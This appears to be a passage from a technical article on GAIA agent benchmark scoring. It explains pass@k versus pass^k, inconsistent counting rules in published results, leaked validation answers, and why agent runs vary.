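A small gap between pass@1 and pass@3 can mean that an agent consistently fails, and an agent that fails every question has no gap at all. In Fan and colleagues' results, Qwen3-8B, the model on which they built Reagent-U, had a pass@1 of 21.4% on the text-only subset and a pass@3 of 24.3%. Two extra attempts gained it three questions, and its results were consistent mostly because it failed 78 of the 103 questions on every attempt. Its gap of 3 points is less than a third of Reagent-U's, although it solves only about half as many questions on a single attempt.

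*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, found the same kind of failure in a whole category of tasks. Eleven of its 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero in that category, the best agent reached 11%, and the failures recurred across attempts. In another category, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it solved each task on either all three attempts or none. The two scores can be equal at any level, including zero.

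Gaps also shrink as scores approach 100%, because pass@3 cannot go any higher. Pass^3 has no such limit above it and can still be well below pass@1. For agents with the same chance on every question, the figures are:

| Pass@1 | Pass@3 | Gap above pass@1 | Pass^3 | Drop below pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 93.6% | 33.6 points | 21.6% | 38.4 points |
| 80% | 99.2% | 19.2 points | 51.2% | 28.8 points |
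| 93% | 99.97% | 7.0 points | 80.4% | 12.6 points |

The agent fails at least one of three attempts on about a fifth of the questions, even though its pass@3 is 93% and the gap looks small. The drop is now almost twice the gap, close to the most that the limits above allow.

The best GAIA agents have reached this range. The entry that led the leaderboard in mid-July 2026 scored 93.4%. Its pass^3 would be about 81% if it had the same chance of success on every question, and 93.4% if it always failed the same 20 questions. The true value is presumably in between, but pass@3 would only help a little in estimating it, because it can exceed pass@1 by less than seven points.

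*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) shows the ceiling effect. It ran each model five times on 467 tasks that require long sequences of calls to software services. The models were nearly equal on pass@5, which ranged from 85.4% to 92.3%, but their pass@1 scores spanned 20.5 points and their pass^5 scores ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. The leading models lost 2 to 4 points between pass@1 and pass^5, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini lost 26. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest pass@5 but was in the middle of the group for consistency.

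## How published GAIA scores were counted

Two agents' pass@1 or pass@3 scores are comparable only if they follow the same rules, and published GAIA scores often do not. Papers put single runs, averages and pass@3 in the same table, sometimes with different question sets and marking methods. A reader can often detect this by checking which scores correspond to a whole number of questions out of 165, 103 or 301.

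### The GAIA team's two rules

Mialon and colleagues ran each model that had an API (a way for programs to send it questions) three times and averaged the results. GPT-4 with plugins had no API, so they entered the questions into ChatGPT by hand. They call the resulting score an "oracle" estimate of what GPT-4 could do if its plugins were stable and it selected them itself. The first published GAIA results therefore compared averages with a score from a different procedure.

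Hugging Face says on the leaderboard that the GAIA authors' own entries show only the best run. If run scores follow a bell curve, the best of three runs beats the average by about 0.85 standard deviations. For the two small agents in *Don't Lose the Thread*, whose run scores had standard deviations of 1.9 and 3.5 points, that would add about 1.6 and 3.0 points, respectively.

Other developers submit a file with one answer per question. The file has no field for how many runs they chose those answers from. The entry that led in mid-July 2026 has "v22" in its name, which suggests a long series of versions but doesn't show how many the company submitted.

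Hugging Face has since closed the validation leaderboard because it was "no longer informative". Developers still publish validation scores, but they now grade their own results against the public answer key and choose their own counting rules.

### Agent KB: three attempts against one

*Agent KB* tests a shared store of problem-solving notes, which a language model wrote from tasks in other benchmarks. The paper reports that the notes improve GPT-4.1's score on the 165 validation questions by 18.79 points, from 55.15% to 73.94%. The lower score is a single attempt without the notes, using smolagents, Hugging Face's open-source agent framework. The higher score is pass@3 with the notes. The same paper also contains the fairer comparisons:

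| Counting rule | Without notes | With notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 91 of 165 (55.2%) | 101 of 165 (61.2%) | 10 questions |
| Pass@2 | 102 of 165 (61.8%) | 111 of 165 (67.3%) | 9 questions |
| Pass@3 | 113 of 165 (68.5%) | 122 of 165 (73.9%) | 9 questions |

The 18.79-point gain equals 31 questions. The agent without notes gains 22 of them from two more attempts alone, so the notes and the other refinements in the pass@3 version account for the remaining nine. With Claude 3.7, the same kind of comparison gives a gain of 27 questions, but only four when both sides have three attempts. The paper's abstract reports the fair pass@1 comparison, a gain of 6.06 points.

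Another table in the paper compares types of notes and shows a rise from 55.15% to 75.15%. The first number matches GPT-4.1's single attempt without notes, and the second matches Claude 3.7's pass@3 with them. The 20-point difference therefore combines the effects of a better model, two extra attempts and the notes.

The pass@2 version also depends on the answer key. In the pass@1 version, the agent tries a question, two helper agents review the attempt and suggest improvements, and the agent tries again. The helpers do not know whether the first answer was right, so a user could run the agent this way on a new question. In the pass@2 version, the agent retries only the questions it got wrong, and identifying those requires the key. As a result, the agent never replaces a correct first answer with a wrong one.

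The main results reasonably compare this version with a baseline that also has two attempts, but the appendix labels this version pass@1. A reader relying on the appendix would mistake 67.3% for a single-attempt score, when the version that works without the key scored 61.2%.

The Agent KB team counted an answer as correct if it meant the same as the answer key, even if the format differed, so its scores may be higher than the official scoring program would have given. The team says it chose pass@3 because most leaderboard entries used it. That was possible on the validation leaderboard, where a developer could use the public key to pick the best of three answers to each question and submit the combined file. It would not work on the test set, because that key is secret. The leaderboard shows one score per entry, so readers cannot check how common the practice was.

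The model that wrote the notes was given examples developed on GAIA tasks. Three computer science students read an agent's logs from these tasks and tried to fix its failures by hand. They wrote instructions based on what worked, tested them on similar GAIA tasks and kept the best 80 as the examples. If the tasks came from the validation set, which seems likely because its answers are public, the developers had already studied some of the questions on which they scored the agent. This would favour the version with notes under every counting rule.

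### JoyAgent-JDGenie and the agents in its table

*JoyAgent-JDGenie*, an October 2025 technical report by a team at the Chinese retailer JD.com, lists exact-match scores of 75.2% at pass@1 and 82.4% at pass@3 for its agent on the validation set. On the test set, the agent scored 67.1% at pass@1.

The report describes pass@1 as an average but does not give the number of runs. The scores at the three levels correspond to exactly 46, 67 and 11 correct answers. An average of three runs would produce whole numbers at all three levels only about one time in 27, so the 75.2% score probably comes from a single run.

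In each attempt, a single agent and a team of agents both work on the question, and another model compares their records and writes the final answer. On their own, the single agent scored 71.5% and the team 70.3%. The combined score still counts as pass@1, although each attempt takes at least as much work as two ordinary ones.

The 75.2% score is also the highest in the report's comparisons of architectures, language models and search engines, all on the validation set. Picking the best of several configurations favours lucky ones, just as picking the best run does. The test score is eight points lower, although the two sets have nearly the same mix of difficulty levels. The difference could be due to chance, tuning on the validation questions, or access to their public answers.

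The report compares its agent with 16 others in one table, and several of the rows follow different rules:

- **Web agents.** Search-o1, WebThinker, WebDancer and WebShaper, which all use open models with 32 billion parameters, have scores that fit the 103-question text-only subset. WebDancer's level scores, for example, are 24 of 39, 26 of 52 and 3 of 12, which add up to its listed pass@1 of 51.5%. JoyAgent's score covers all 165 questions.
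- **OAgents.** This open-source agent has a listed pass@1 of 66.7% (110 questions) and a pass@3 of 73.9% (122 questions). Its level scores correspond to 44, 64 and 14 correct answers, which add up to 122, so they are pass@3 scores. OAgents seems to beat JoyAgent at Level 3 by 54% to 42%, but it had three attempts at each question and JoyAgent had one.
- **OWL.** The table lists this agent at 69.1% under pass@1. *Agent KB* labels two OWL scores with other models, 60.6% and 58.2%, as pass@3. If OWL's developers always counted that way, the 69.1% is also a pass@3 score, and JoyAgent's lead is larger than it looks.
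- **Open Deep Research.** Its level scores, with OpenAI's o1 as the model, are identical to those of the smolagents baseline in *Agent KB*, where the model is GPT-4.1. The JoyAgent team copied this row from the OAgents paper. Two models could match at all three levels by chance, but it is more likely that one of the papers has the wrong model name.

The OAgents pass@1 score corresponds to a whole number of questions. Either a single run or the best of three runs would give a whole number, so the table does not show which one was reported. An average is less likely. OpenAI's Deep Research, by contrast, has a Level 1 score equivalent to 39.4 of 53 questions, which no single run on that set could produce.

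### Smaller question sets and other markers

In *MCP-Flow*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to choose and call software tools, then had them make the first tool call for a larger agent on GAIA. GPT-4o judged whether the agent succeeded. All six GAIA success rates they report correspond to whole numbers out of 103, so they probably used the text-only subset and a single run. With Claude 4 Sonnet as the main model, the score rose from 55.34% to 57.28%. Wang and colleagues describe this as a 4% gain, which is relative to the starting score. The difference is two questions, so a couple of borderline verdicts from the judge could produce or erase it.

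The same name can also refer to different question sets. *VeRO* (2026), which studies AI agents that improve other agents by rewriting their prompts and code, uses "GAIA validation" to mean 87 held-out questions, about half the usual 165. It repeats each configuration four times and reports "lift", the largest gain over the starting score in any round of rewriting. Lift is a poor estimate of how much better the final agent would do on its next run, because the highest of several noisy scores would tend to exceed the starting score even if none of the rewrites helped.

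*Do More Agents Help?* (2026) is easier to interpret because it reports a single GAIA run on all 165 validation questions, and three runs on each of its ten other benchmarks. It also gives the number of correct answers, so readers can recalculate every percentage. One run is not much evidence, but readers can tell that the score is not an average. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, recommends repeated evaluations instead of "cherry-picking a single best run", and asks developers of software agents to disclose retries and human help.

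### A company recounts 803 attempts

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (July 2026) is the most detailed public account of how a GAIA score came to be wrong. It evaluates Leni, an AI business analyst, and was written by the chief executive and staff of the company that makes Leni. The paper withdraws the company's earlier reported score of 77.6% on the validation set (128 of 165 questions).

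The Leni team exported every GAIA attempt in its database, a total of 803 from seven rounds of testing in March and April 2026. It then marked all of them again with the official scoring program. Of the 803 attempts, 218 already had marks, and the program agreed with every one. The marking was therefore sound, and the error lay in which attempts the company had counted:

| Level | Earlier report | How the company chose attempts | Corrected pass@1 |
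|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 47 of 53 | Best of three | 44 of 53 |
| Level 2 | 65 of 86 | Single attempt | 65 of 86 |
| Level 3 | 16 of 26 | Attempts from more than one round of testing | 15 of 26 |
| Total | 128 of 165 (77.6%) | Mixed | 124 of 165 (75.2%) |

"Best of three" here must mean the best answer to each question rather than the best complete run, because no complete Level 1 run scored more than 44. The old total therefore combined a pass@3 score at Level 1, a pass@1 score at Level 2 and a mixture of the two at Level 3.

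Correcting Leni's score from 77.6% to 75.2% changes two conclusions. The paper estimates, from their published scores on each difficulty level, that the competing agents Genspark and Manus scored about 75.4% and 73.4%. Leni's original score was higher than both, but its corrected score is about the same as Genspark's. The team had also believed that Leni's self-checking step helped more on tasks with long chains of steps, such as those in GAIA. The team estimated that Leni would score about 74% without this step, so the correction reduces the step's apparent benefit from 3.6 points to about one. The paper now says that the data do not support the earlier belief. The 74% figure is also uncertain because the team did not record how it selected the attempts used for that estimate.

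The new pass@1 counts the final agent version's last completed attempt at each question, so it is not an average either. The paper says the team specified this rule in advance, but the team applied it in a recount of existing attempts.

The choice of rule makes little difference here. Leni completed four full runs of Level 1, which scored 44, 43, 43 and 43. The corrected result equals the best of these, and using their average of 43.25 would lower the overall score from 75.2% to 74.7%. Two of the runs differed by only one in total but disagreed on five questions, because one run got three right that the other missed and missed two that the other got right.

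The pass@1 rule skips unfinished attempts, which a user would experience as failures. The paper reports two further Level 1 runs in which infrastructure failures left three or four questions unanswered. Counting only completed attempts could matter more for another agent. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) is stricter and counts timeouts and unrecoverable errors as wrong answers.

The paper also reports that 137 questions, or 83.0%, were solved in at least one stored attempt. Each question had almost five attempts on average, but the number varied by level. The 83.0% is therefore not pass@3, or pass@k for any single k, and the paper rightly advises against comparing it with other scores.

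Leni's developers ran this evaluation themselves, and nobody has replicated it. They have not submitted the agent to the test set, but they published their marking script and their records, including those of unfavourable runs, so outsiders can check the recount. No other paper in this section offers as much evidence for its GAIA score.

### Leaked answers

An agent with web search can come across the public validation answers. The annotators avoided questions whose answers were already online, but the benchmark's release then put the validation answers online. Research papers can also expose answers by printing examples. The 2023 GAIA paper contains at least four questions with answers, and the appendix of *Agent KB* has worked examples that appear to come from the validation set.

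The Leni team searched all 803 stored attempts for the web addresses of known GAIA material, such as the dataset's pages, the GAIA paper and copies of the questions in other projects. It found such addresses in 25 attempts at 12 questions. Nearly all the addresses appeared in search results, and the agent rarely opened the pages. But a search result can show part of a page's text, so the team could not rule out that the agent had used an answer from one.

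Seven of the 25 attempts counted towards the corrected pass@1, and all seven were correct. An agent that is right 75% of the time would get all seven right about 13% of the time without any leak, so this does not prove that leaked answers helped. If all seven are counted as failures, the score falls to 117 of 165, or 70.9%. The paper calls this a conservative lower bound, but that bound accounts only for the addresses on the team's list. The agent may have found answers elsewhere, or the underlying models may have memorised them in training.

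Leaks can affect pass@3 more than pass@1, because each attempt is another chance to find the answer. Suppose an agent would solve a question with probability p on its own, and has a separate probability q of finding and using a leaked answer. An attempt now fails only if both routes fail, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The leak therefore raises the two scores by:

- pass@1: q(1 − p)
- pass@3: (1 − p)³ × [1 − (1 − q)³]

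With a 5% chance of finding the answer on each attempt, the increases are:

| Chance of solving the question without a leak | Increase in pass@1 | Increase in pass@3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 points | 14.3 points |
| 20% | 4.0 points | 7.3 points |
| 50% | 2.5 points | 1.8 points |
| 80% | 1.0 points | 0.1 points |

Rare leaks raise pass@3 more than pass@1 on questions the agent would otherwise solve less than about 42% of the time, and raise pass@1 more on easier questions. An agent that usually solves a question would probably have solved it within three attempts anyway, so a leak adds almost nothing to its pass@3.

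A leak's effect on the whole benchmark depends on how many hard questions remain. Leni failed 28 of the 165 questions in every stored attempt. If an agent could solve 28 questions only through a leak that worked in 5% of attempts, it would gain an average of 1.4 questions at pass@1 and four at pass@3. The leak would add about 1.6 points to the gap between the two scores, which a reader might mistake for untapped ability.

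This calculation assumes that attempts find leaks independently. If a question always leads the agent to the same search results, the agent finds the leak every time or never, and extra attempts don't change its chance of finding it. Leni's records suggest something in between. If its attempts were spread evenly over the questions, a suspicious address appeared in about 43% of the attempts at the 12 affected questions. At that rate, at least one of three attempts would include such an address about 81% of the time. Both numbers are probably somewhat too high, because they leave out questions where an address could have appeared but didn't.

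The simplest protection is to search the records afterwards, as the Leni team did, and report the score with and without the suspicious attempts. A developer could also use the list of addresses to filter the search results before the agent sees them. Nobody would then need to determine whether the agent had used what it saw. Neither method catches copies at unknown addresses or answers that a model has memorised.

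The Leni team separately checked its training data for benchmark questions. It searched 30,104 user messages, a source of training data for the small models inside its agent, for long sequences of words shared with the questions. Four messages matched, containing two GAIA questions and one from an internal test set. The team traced all four to staff who had typed in benchmark questions while testing the product. It says it excludes staff accounts from training, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

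Developers can also avoid creating new leaks. Hugging Face asks them not to repost the validation set or train on it. *ChromaFlow* (2026), a study of an agent with added planning and recovery steps, publishes only overall results. It withholds the questions, the agent's answers, the correct answers, the web addresses and the records of each attempt, so nobody outside the project can recount its score. The Leni team published its agent's final answers so others can check its correction, but this also puts another set of mostly correct GAIA answers online.

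The test set gives a headline score the best protection against leaked answers. But the leaderboard does not report pass@3, and developers cannot calculate it without the answer key. Published pass@3 scores for GAIA therefore come from the validation set, where leaks are most likely.

### The scores with their counting rules

| System | Date | Question set | Counting rule | Runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
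| smolagents with GPT-4.1 | 2025 | Validation, 165 | Pass@1 | 1 | 55.2% |
| smolagents with GPT-4.1 | 2025 | Validation, 165 | Pass@3 | 3 | 68.5% |
| Agent KB with GPT-4.1 | 2025 | Validation, 165 | Pass@1 | 1 | 61.2% |
| Agent KB with GPT-4.1 | 2025 | Validation, 165 | Second attempt only at questions known to be wrong | 1, plus retries | 67.3% |
| Agent KB with GPT-4.1 | 2025 | Validation, 165 | Pass@3 | 3 | 73.9% |
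| WebDancer-32B, from *JoyAgent-JDGenie* | 2025 | Text-only, 103 | Listed as pass@1 | Not stated | 51.5% |
| OAgents, from *JoyAgent-JDGenie* | 2025 | Validation, 165 | Listed as pass@1 | Not stated | 66.7% |
| OAgents, from *JoyAgent-JDGenie* | 2025 | Validation, 165 | Pass@3 | 3 | 73.9% |
| JoyAgent-JDGenie | October 2025 | Validation, 165 | Pass@1, described as an average | Not stated, probably 1 | 75.2% |
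| JoyAgent-JDGenie | October 2025 | Validation, 165 | Pass@3 | 3 | 82.4% |
| JoyAgent-JDGenie | October 2025 | Test, 301 | Pass@1 | 1 submission | 67.1% |
| MCP-Flow with Claude 4 Sonnet | 2025 | Probably text-only, 103 | Success rate, judged by GPT-4o | Not stated, probably 1 | 57.3% |
| Leni, withdrawn score | 2026 | Validation, 165 | Mixture of best of three and single attempts | Varied by level | 77.6% |
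| Leni, corrected score | July 2026 | Validation, 165 | Last completed attempt | 1 attempt per question | 75.2% |
| Leni, all attempts | July 2026 | Validation, 165 | Any stored attempt correct | Varied, about 5 on average | 83.0% |
| CustomGPT.ai | June 2026 | Test, 301 | One submission, the better of at least two entries | 1 submission | 93.4% |

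## Why the same agent passes a question once and fails it the next time

Mialon and colleagues wrote in 2023 that GAIA is "robust to the randomness of token generation" because it marks only the final answer, and each question has a single correct one. This is true of differences in wording. An agent can describe its work differently every time and still pass the clinical trial question, as long as its final answer is "90".

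An agent generates tokens to choose its searches and to decide when to stop looking, and random differences in those tokens can lead to a different final answer. Marking only the final answer doesn't prevent this, and may make the score more sensitive to it, because an attempt that goes wrong at the last of eight steps gets the same zero as one that goes wrong at the first. Mialon and colleagues averaged three runs wherever they could, which would be unnecessary if scores didn't vary.

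### Sampling and arithmetic

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, starts with how a language model picks each token. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, software converts the scores into probabilities, and a decoder typically draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. The small agents in *Don't Lose the Thread* ran at a temperature of 0.7, and one of them scored anywhere from 36.9% to 47.6% on GAIA's text-only subset.

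Even a tiny chance of drawing a different token adds up over a long attempt. If two attempts that have matched so far have a 99.9% chance of matching at each new token, they have a 37% chance of being identical after 1,000 tokens and less than 1% after 5,000.

Some randomness can remain even at temperature 0, where the decoder always takes the highest-scoring token, because the scores themselves can change slightly from run to run. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

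A model's token scores come from very long sums, and servers usually process several users' requests together in a batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast software chooses the order of addition according to the shape of the computation, which depends on the batch. A different order can change the last digit of a score, and when two tokens are nearly tied for the highest score, that can change which one the decoder picks. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, who consider changes in batch size, caused by varying server load, the main reason that identical requests get different responses.

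*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that running one prompt 1,000 times on standard software produced 80 different completions. After the researchers rewrote the key operations to add numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests were processed together, all 1,000 completions were identical, though the software ran more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the fix into SGLang, an open-source program for running models, but developers who use a model through a company's API cannot install it themselves.

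Bjarnason and colleagues' coding agents were not more consistent at temperature 0 either. In all six pairings of a model and a scaffold, the standard deviation of the run scores was at least as high at temperature 0 as at the temperature the model's developers recommend. Ten runs per setting are too few to establish that temperature 0 increased the variation, but the results show no sign of the expected decrease. One agent's score also dropped from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature 0.

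### Websites, tools and the marking program

GAIA agents also depend on things that no model setting controls. Hydari and Iqbal note that fixing the random seed, the starting value for the model's random sampling, cannot keep a web page unchanged or stop a request from timing out. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, describes live search services as black boxes whose content keeps changing. *TimeWarp* (2026) reports that CAPTCHAs interfere with automated tests on the live web and will probably become more restrictive.

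The effect of this on pass@3 depends on when the attempts take place. An agent that makes all three attempts in one afternoon will mostly find the same pages, so a page that disappeared last year will be missing for all three. If the attempts are months apart, the pages may differ, and possibly the model too, since companies can change the model behind an API. In that case, the attempts no longer share the single success probability that the formulas for pass@3 and pass^3 assume.

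Some newer benchmarks avoid the problem by giving agents a fixed collection of documents. *BrowseComp-Plus* does this, and *DRBench Pro* (2026) has a test setting in which every model searches the same copy of English Wikipedia from July 2026. A fixed collection makes runs easier to compare, but GAIA's designers chose the open, changing web, so an agent's ability to cope with it is part of what they wanted to measure.

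Tool failures can go unnoticed. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), a simulation in which language models manage a supply chain, 22 of the 288 calls to a DeepSeek model failed in the first round. The simulation treated each failure as a decision to order nothing and logged it as a rule violation. Eight calls to a second model, Luna, failed because the account allowed only 20 requests per minute, and slowing the requests down fixed the problem. On GAIA, an agent could similarly mistake a failed search for one that found nothing, and might then guess.

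The official GAIA marking program adds no randomness, because it always gives identical answers the same mark. A difference in punctuation can still change whether an answer passes, as with the comma in the astronaut's minutes. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* tested another benchmark's graders by running them five times on the same saved work, and the verdicts were identical on all 108 tasks.

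Graders that measure something noisy are less stable. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which scores agents on how much they speed up programs, re-marked the same submissions and attributed about a third of the variance between runs to the marking, though that estimate is very imprecise. Studies that use a language model to mark GAIA answers could easily run the same check by having the model mark one set of saved answers twice.

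### How a small early difference grows

After each action, an agent adds the result to the text that the model reads before its next action. A different word in a search query can bring up different pages, and those pages influence every later step. The agent may still reach the same answer another way, or it may accept a wrong fact and base later steps on it.

The largest study of this process used coding tasks rather than GAIA. Bjarnason and colleagues combined three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on 500 software repair tasks, producing 60,000 trajectories. For each combination, the scores of the best and worst runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. A developer who ran an agent once before and once after a change could therefore see a gain of two or three points even if the change did nothing.

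In a token-by-token comparison of pairs of runs, the median first difference came within the first 1% of the trajectory. For one agent, it came at the fifth token after the shared instructions at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0, so removing random sampling only delayed the first difference.

One example is a task from Django, a framework for building websites. The agent had to make a class called Paginator work with Python's standard way of looping over items. Two attempts at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens. One then continued "Let me search for the Paginator class", and the other "Let me check the Django source code".

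In the first attempt, the agent searched a single file. It found the right file but inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second attempt, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code, put the method in the right place and passed.

The example does not prove that the choice of phrase decided the outcome, because the first attempt had the correct file open and could still have made the correct edit. An early first difference is also weak evidence, since almost any change of wording counts as a difference, even one that has no effect on what the agent does. Two successful attempts may diverge just as early as a success and a failure. A stronger test would restart many attempts from just before and just after the split and compare their success rates.

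In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) compared actions instead of tokens, on questions closer to GAIA's. Mehta ran agents based on four models, each ten times per question, on 200 HotpotQA questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Ten runs of the same question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model. With a Llama model, the runs first diverged at the second step on about half the questions.

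Agents answered 82% to 87% of questions correctly when their ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and 41% to 65% when the runs followed four or more. The difference remained after Mehta controlled for difficulty. Varied behaviour may not cause the wrong answers, though, because an agent may try more things when it is struggling.

The KTH figures may not carry over to GAIA. The live web adds variation to GAIA runs, and the validation set has a third as many questions, so chance has more effect on the total. On the other hand, a GAIA answer is often a single fact that an agent can reach by several routes, while a software repair has to work in every detail the tests check.

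### Some questions are much less stable than others

Chance does not affect all questions equally. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, another study of coding agents, ran an agent based on the open model GLM-5.1 five times on 16 scenarios. Each scenario had two versions, one with a neutral simulated user and one with a rude one, which made 32 test points. Automatic checks decided whether each attempt passed:

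| Passes in five attempts | Test points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 |

On 16 of the 32 points, the agent had mixed results, succeeding on some attempts and failing on others. Its pass@1 was 72.5%, and the counting formulas give a pass@3 of 91.6% and a pass^3 of 53.1%. If every point had the same 72.5% chance of success, about 26 would have had mixed results, so the inconsistency is concentrated in fewer points than equal chances would produce.

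Podivilov and colleagues call the unstable points a small set, but they make up half the benchmark. The team chose a mid-range model because they expected its results to vary, so a stronger agent might have fewer unstable points. Still, the variation seems to come mainly from the agent's work. The study's overall quality score combines the automatic checks with ratings by a language model, and the checks accounted for 60.5% of its variance between runs.

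*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, published in October 2026, found instability in a smaller share of tasks. Its Sonnet 4.6 agent attempted 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional assignments. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once. It passed 12 of those, or 14% of all 87 tasks, on some attempts but not others.

Which tasks are unstable depends on the agent. On 50 of these tasks, the share that moved between passing, partial credit and failing ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Sonnet 4.6. The set of unstable tasks can also change for a single agent. In the original five runs of 87 tasks, about a quarter moved between these categories for Sonnet. At that rate, the new round of five runs on 50 of them should have found about 13 unstable tasks, but it found 23. Conditions may have changed between the two rounds. Five attempts are also too few to identify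 unstable tasks reliably, because an agent with a 95% chance of passing a task will pass all five attempts 77% of the time.

### Whether a timeout counts as a failure

*EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small models, gives an agent five minutes and at most 20 tool calls for each GAIA question. If a tool fails, the software retries it up to three times, after waits of one, two and four seconds. If the agent runs out of time, the question counts as wrong. Human checkers took longer than five minutes on average even at Level 1, so the limit is tight even for software that reads quickly. An agent that usually needs four and a half minutes may pass on one attempt and fail on the next because a server was slow.

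A generous time limit makes such cases rarer. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, allows eight hours per task, and the strongest models now rarely or never run out of time. But extra resources can also make the test easier. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises an Anthropic experiment that ran an earlier version of Terminal-Bench with six allocations of computing resources. Scores differed by six percentage points between the smallest and largest allocations. Increasing resources to about three times the specified amount mainly reduced spurious crashes. Beyond that, agents solved problems they could not solve before.

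Benchmarks disagree about what to do with unfinished attempts:

- **Mark whatever is there.** *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a paper on Terminal-Bench, marks the files that an agent leaves behind when time runs out, and 11.8% of these attempts pass. Its analysis leaves out other infrastructure errors, which affected about 27% of all attempts. An unfinished GAIA attempt usually has no final answer to mark.
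- **Rerun only what failed before the start.** *InfraBench* (2026) repeats an attempt if the test environment fails to start. Once the agent has begun, a timeout gets no second chance, and neither does an agent that breaks its own environment.
- **Publish two scores.** *TerminalWorld* (2026) divides the number of passes by all attempts, and also by the attempts in which the test software worked. It counts timeouts as failures in both.

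The way a developer scores unfinished attempts can easily affect an agent's score by more than the differences between agents. Suppose an agent gets 105 of GAIA's 165 validation questions right and 45 wrong, and does not finish 15. Its score is 63.6% if unfinished attempts count as failures and 70.0% if the developer leaves them out.

The effect on pass@3 is different. Suppose an outside fault stops each attempt with probability f, and the agent otherwise succeeds with probability p. If the tester reruns the stopped attempts, the success probability per attempt stays at p. If they count as failures, it becomes p(1 − f), which then replaces p in all three formulas. With faults in 10% of attempts, the scores are:

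| Chance of success without a fault | Stopped attempts | Pass@1 | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Rerun | 90.0% | 99.9% | 72.9% |
| 90% | Count as failures | 81.0% | 99.3% | 53.1% |
| 50% | Rerun | 50.0% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 50% | Count as failures | 45.0% | 83.4% | 9.1% |
| 20% | Rerun | 20.0% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| 20% | Count as failures | 18.0% | 44.9% | 0.6% |

On a question that the agent nearly always solves, counting faults as failures lowers pass@1 by nine points but pass@3 by less than one, so the gap between them grows from 9.9 to 18.3 points even though the agent has not changed. On a hard question, pass@3 falls more than pass@1.

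These figures assume that faults occur independently in each attempt. If an outage stops either all three attempts at a question or none of them, pass@3 on the easy question falls from 99.9% to 89.9%. Spreading the attempts over several days makes it less likely that one outage will stop all three.

Leaving out a stopped attempt without rerunning it can also leave a question with only two attempts, and the counting formula for pass@3 needs at least three. Dropping those questions would tend to remove the slow and difficult ones.

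The decision to rerun an attempt should not depend on whether its answer was right. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, and 10% of its attempts hit a brief fault that does not affect the answer. A tester who reruns only the wrong attempts in that 10% raises the expected pass@1 to 52.5%. *Async-RBench* (2026) sensibly allows a rerun only if a documented infrastructure fault made the attempt impossible to score. The new result replaces the old one, and testers cannot pick the best of several valid attempts.

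It is not always clear whether the agent or the tester is responsible for a failure. In the second round of *MANGO Arena*, seven DeepSeek calls returned no answer because the model had used its entire 12,000-token allowance on hidden reasoning. That looks like the agent's failure, whereas the limit on Luna's account was the tester's problem.

Kimi K2.6, which came last in *AgentLens*, is a harder case. Podivilov and colleagues blame a bug at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models, for garbling the agent's tool calls. But most reviews of the agent's attempts also noted that it kept sending nearly the same faulty call after an error message had listed the missing fields, so a better agent might have worked around the bug.

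For GAIA, it seems fairest to rerun attempts stopped by a fault in the tester's own setup and to count everything else as the agent's result, including timeouts and websites that block the agent, because a user would face those too. The tester should also report how many attempts never received a score. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) does this for its additional experiments, in which 11 of 2,073 attempts went unscored.

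## What repeated runs of fifteen models on GAIA found

For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, researchers at Princeton University ran 15 models five times each on all 165 GAIA validation questions to measure how much results vary from run to run. They also tested the agents with reworded questions, faulty tools and altered data formats, and asked them how confident they were in their answers. The models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and their release dates range from March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) to May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash).

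Every model ran in the same scaffold, which let it browse the web, run code and read files, with a limit of ten minutes per question. Models with a temperature setting ran at 0, and the six reasoning models without one used their providers' defaults.

The study divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, four concerns that recur in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Its scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Princeton's online dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, shows the current results, which differ from those in the paper's first version.

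### Outcome consistency

Outcome consistency measures how uniformly an agent passes or fails the same question. If it succeeded on a share p of its attempts at a question, that question scores (2p − 1)². With five attempts there are three possible scores:

- Five successes, or none: (2 × 1 − 1)² = 1
- Four successes, or one: (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36
- Three successes, or two: (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04

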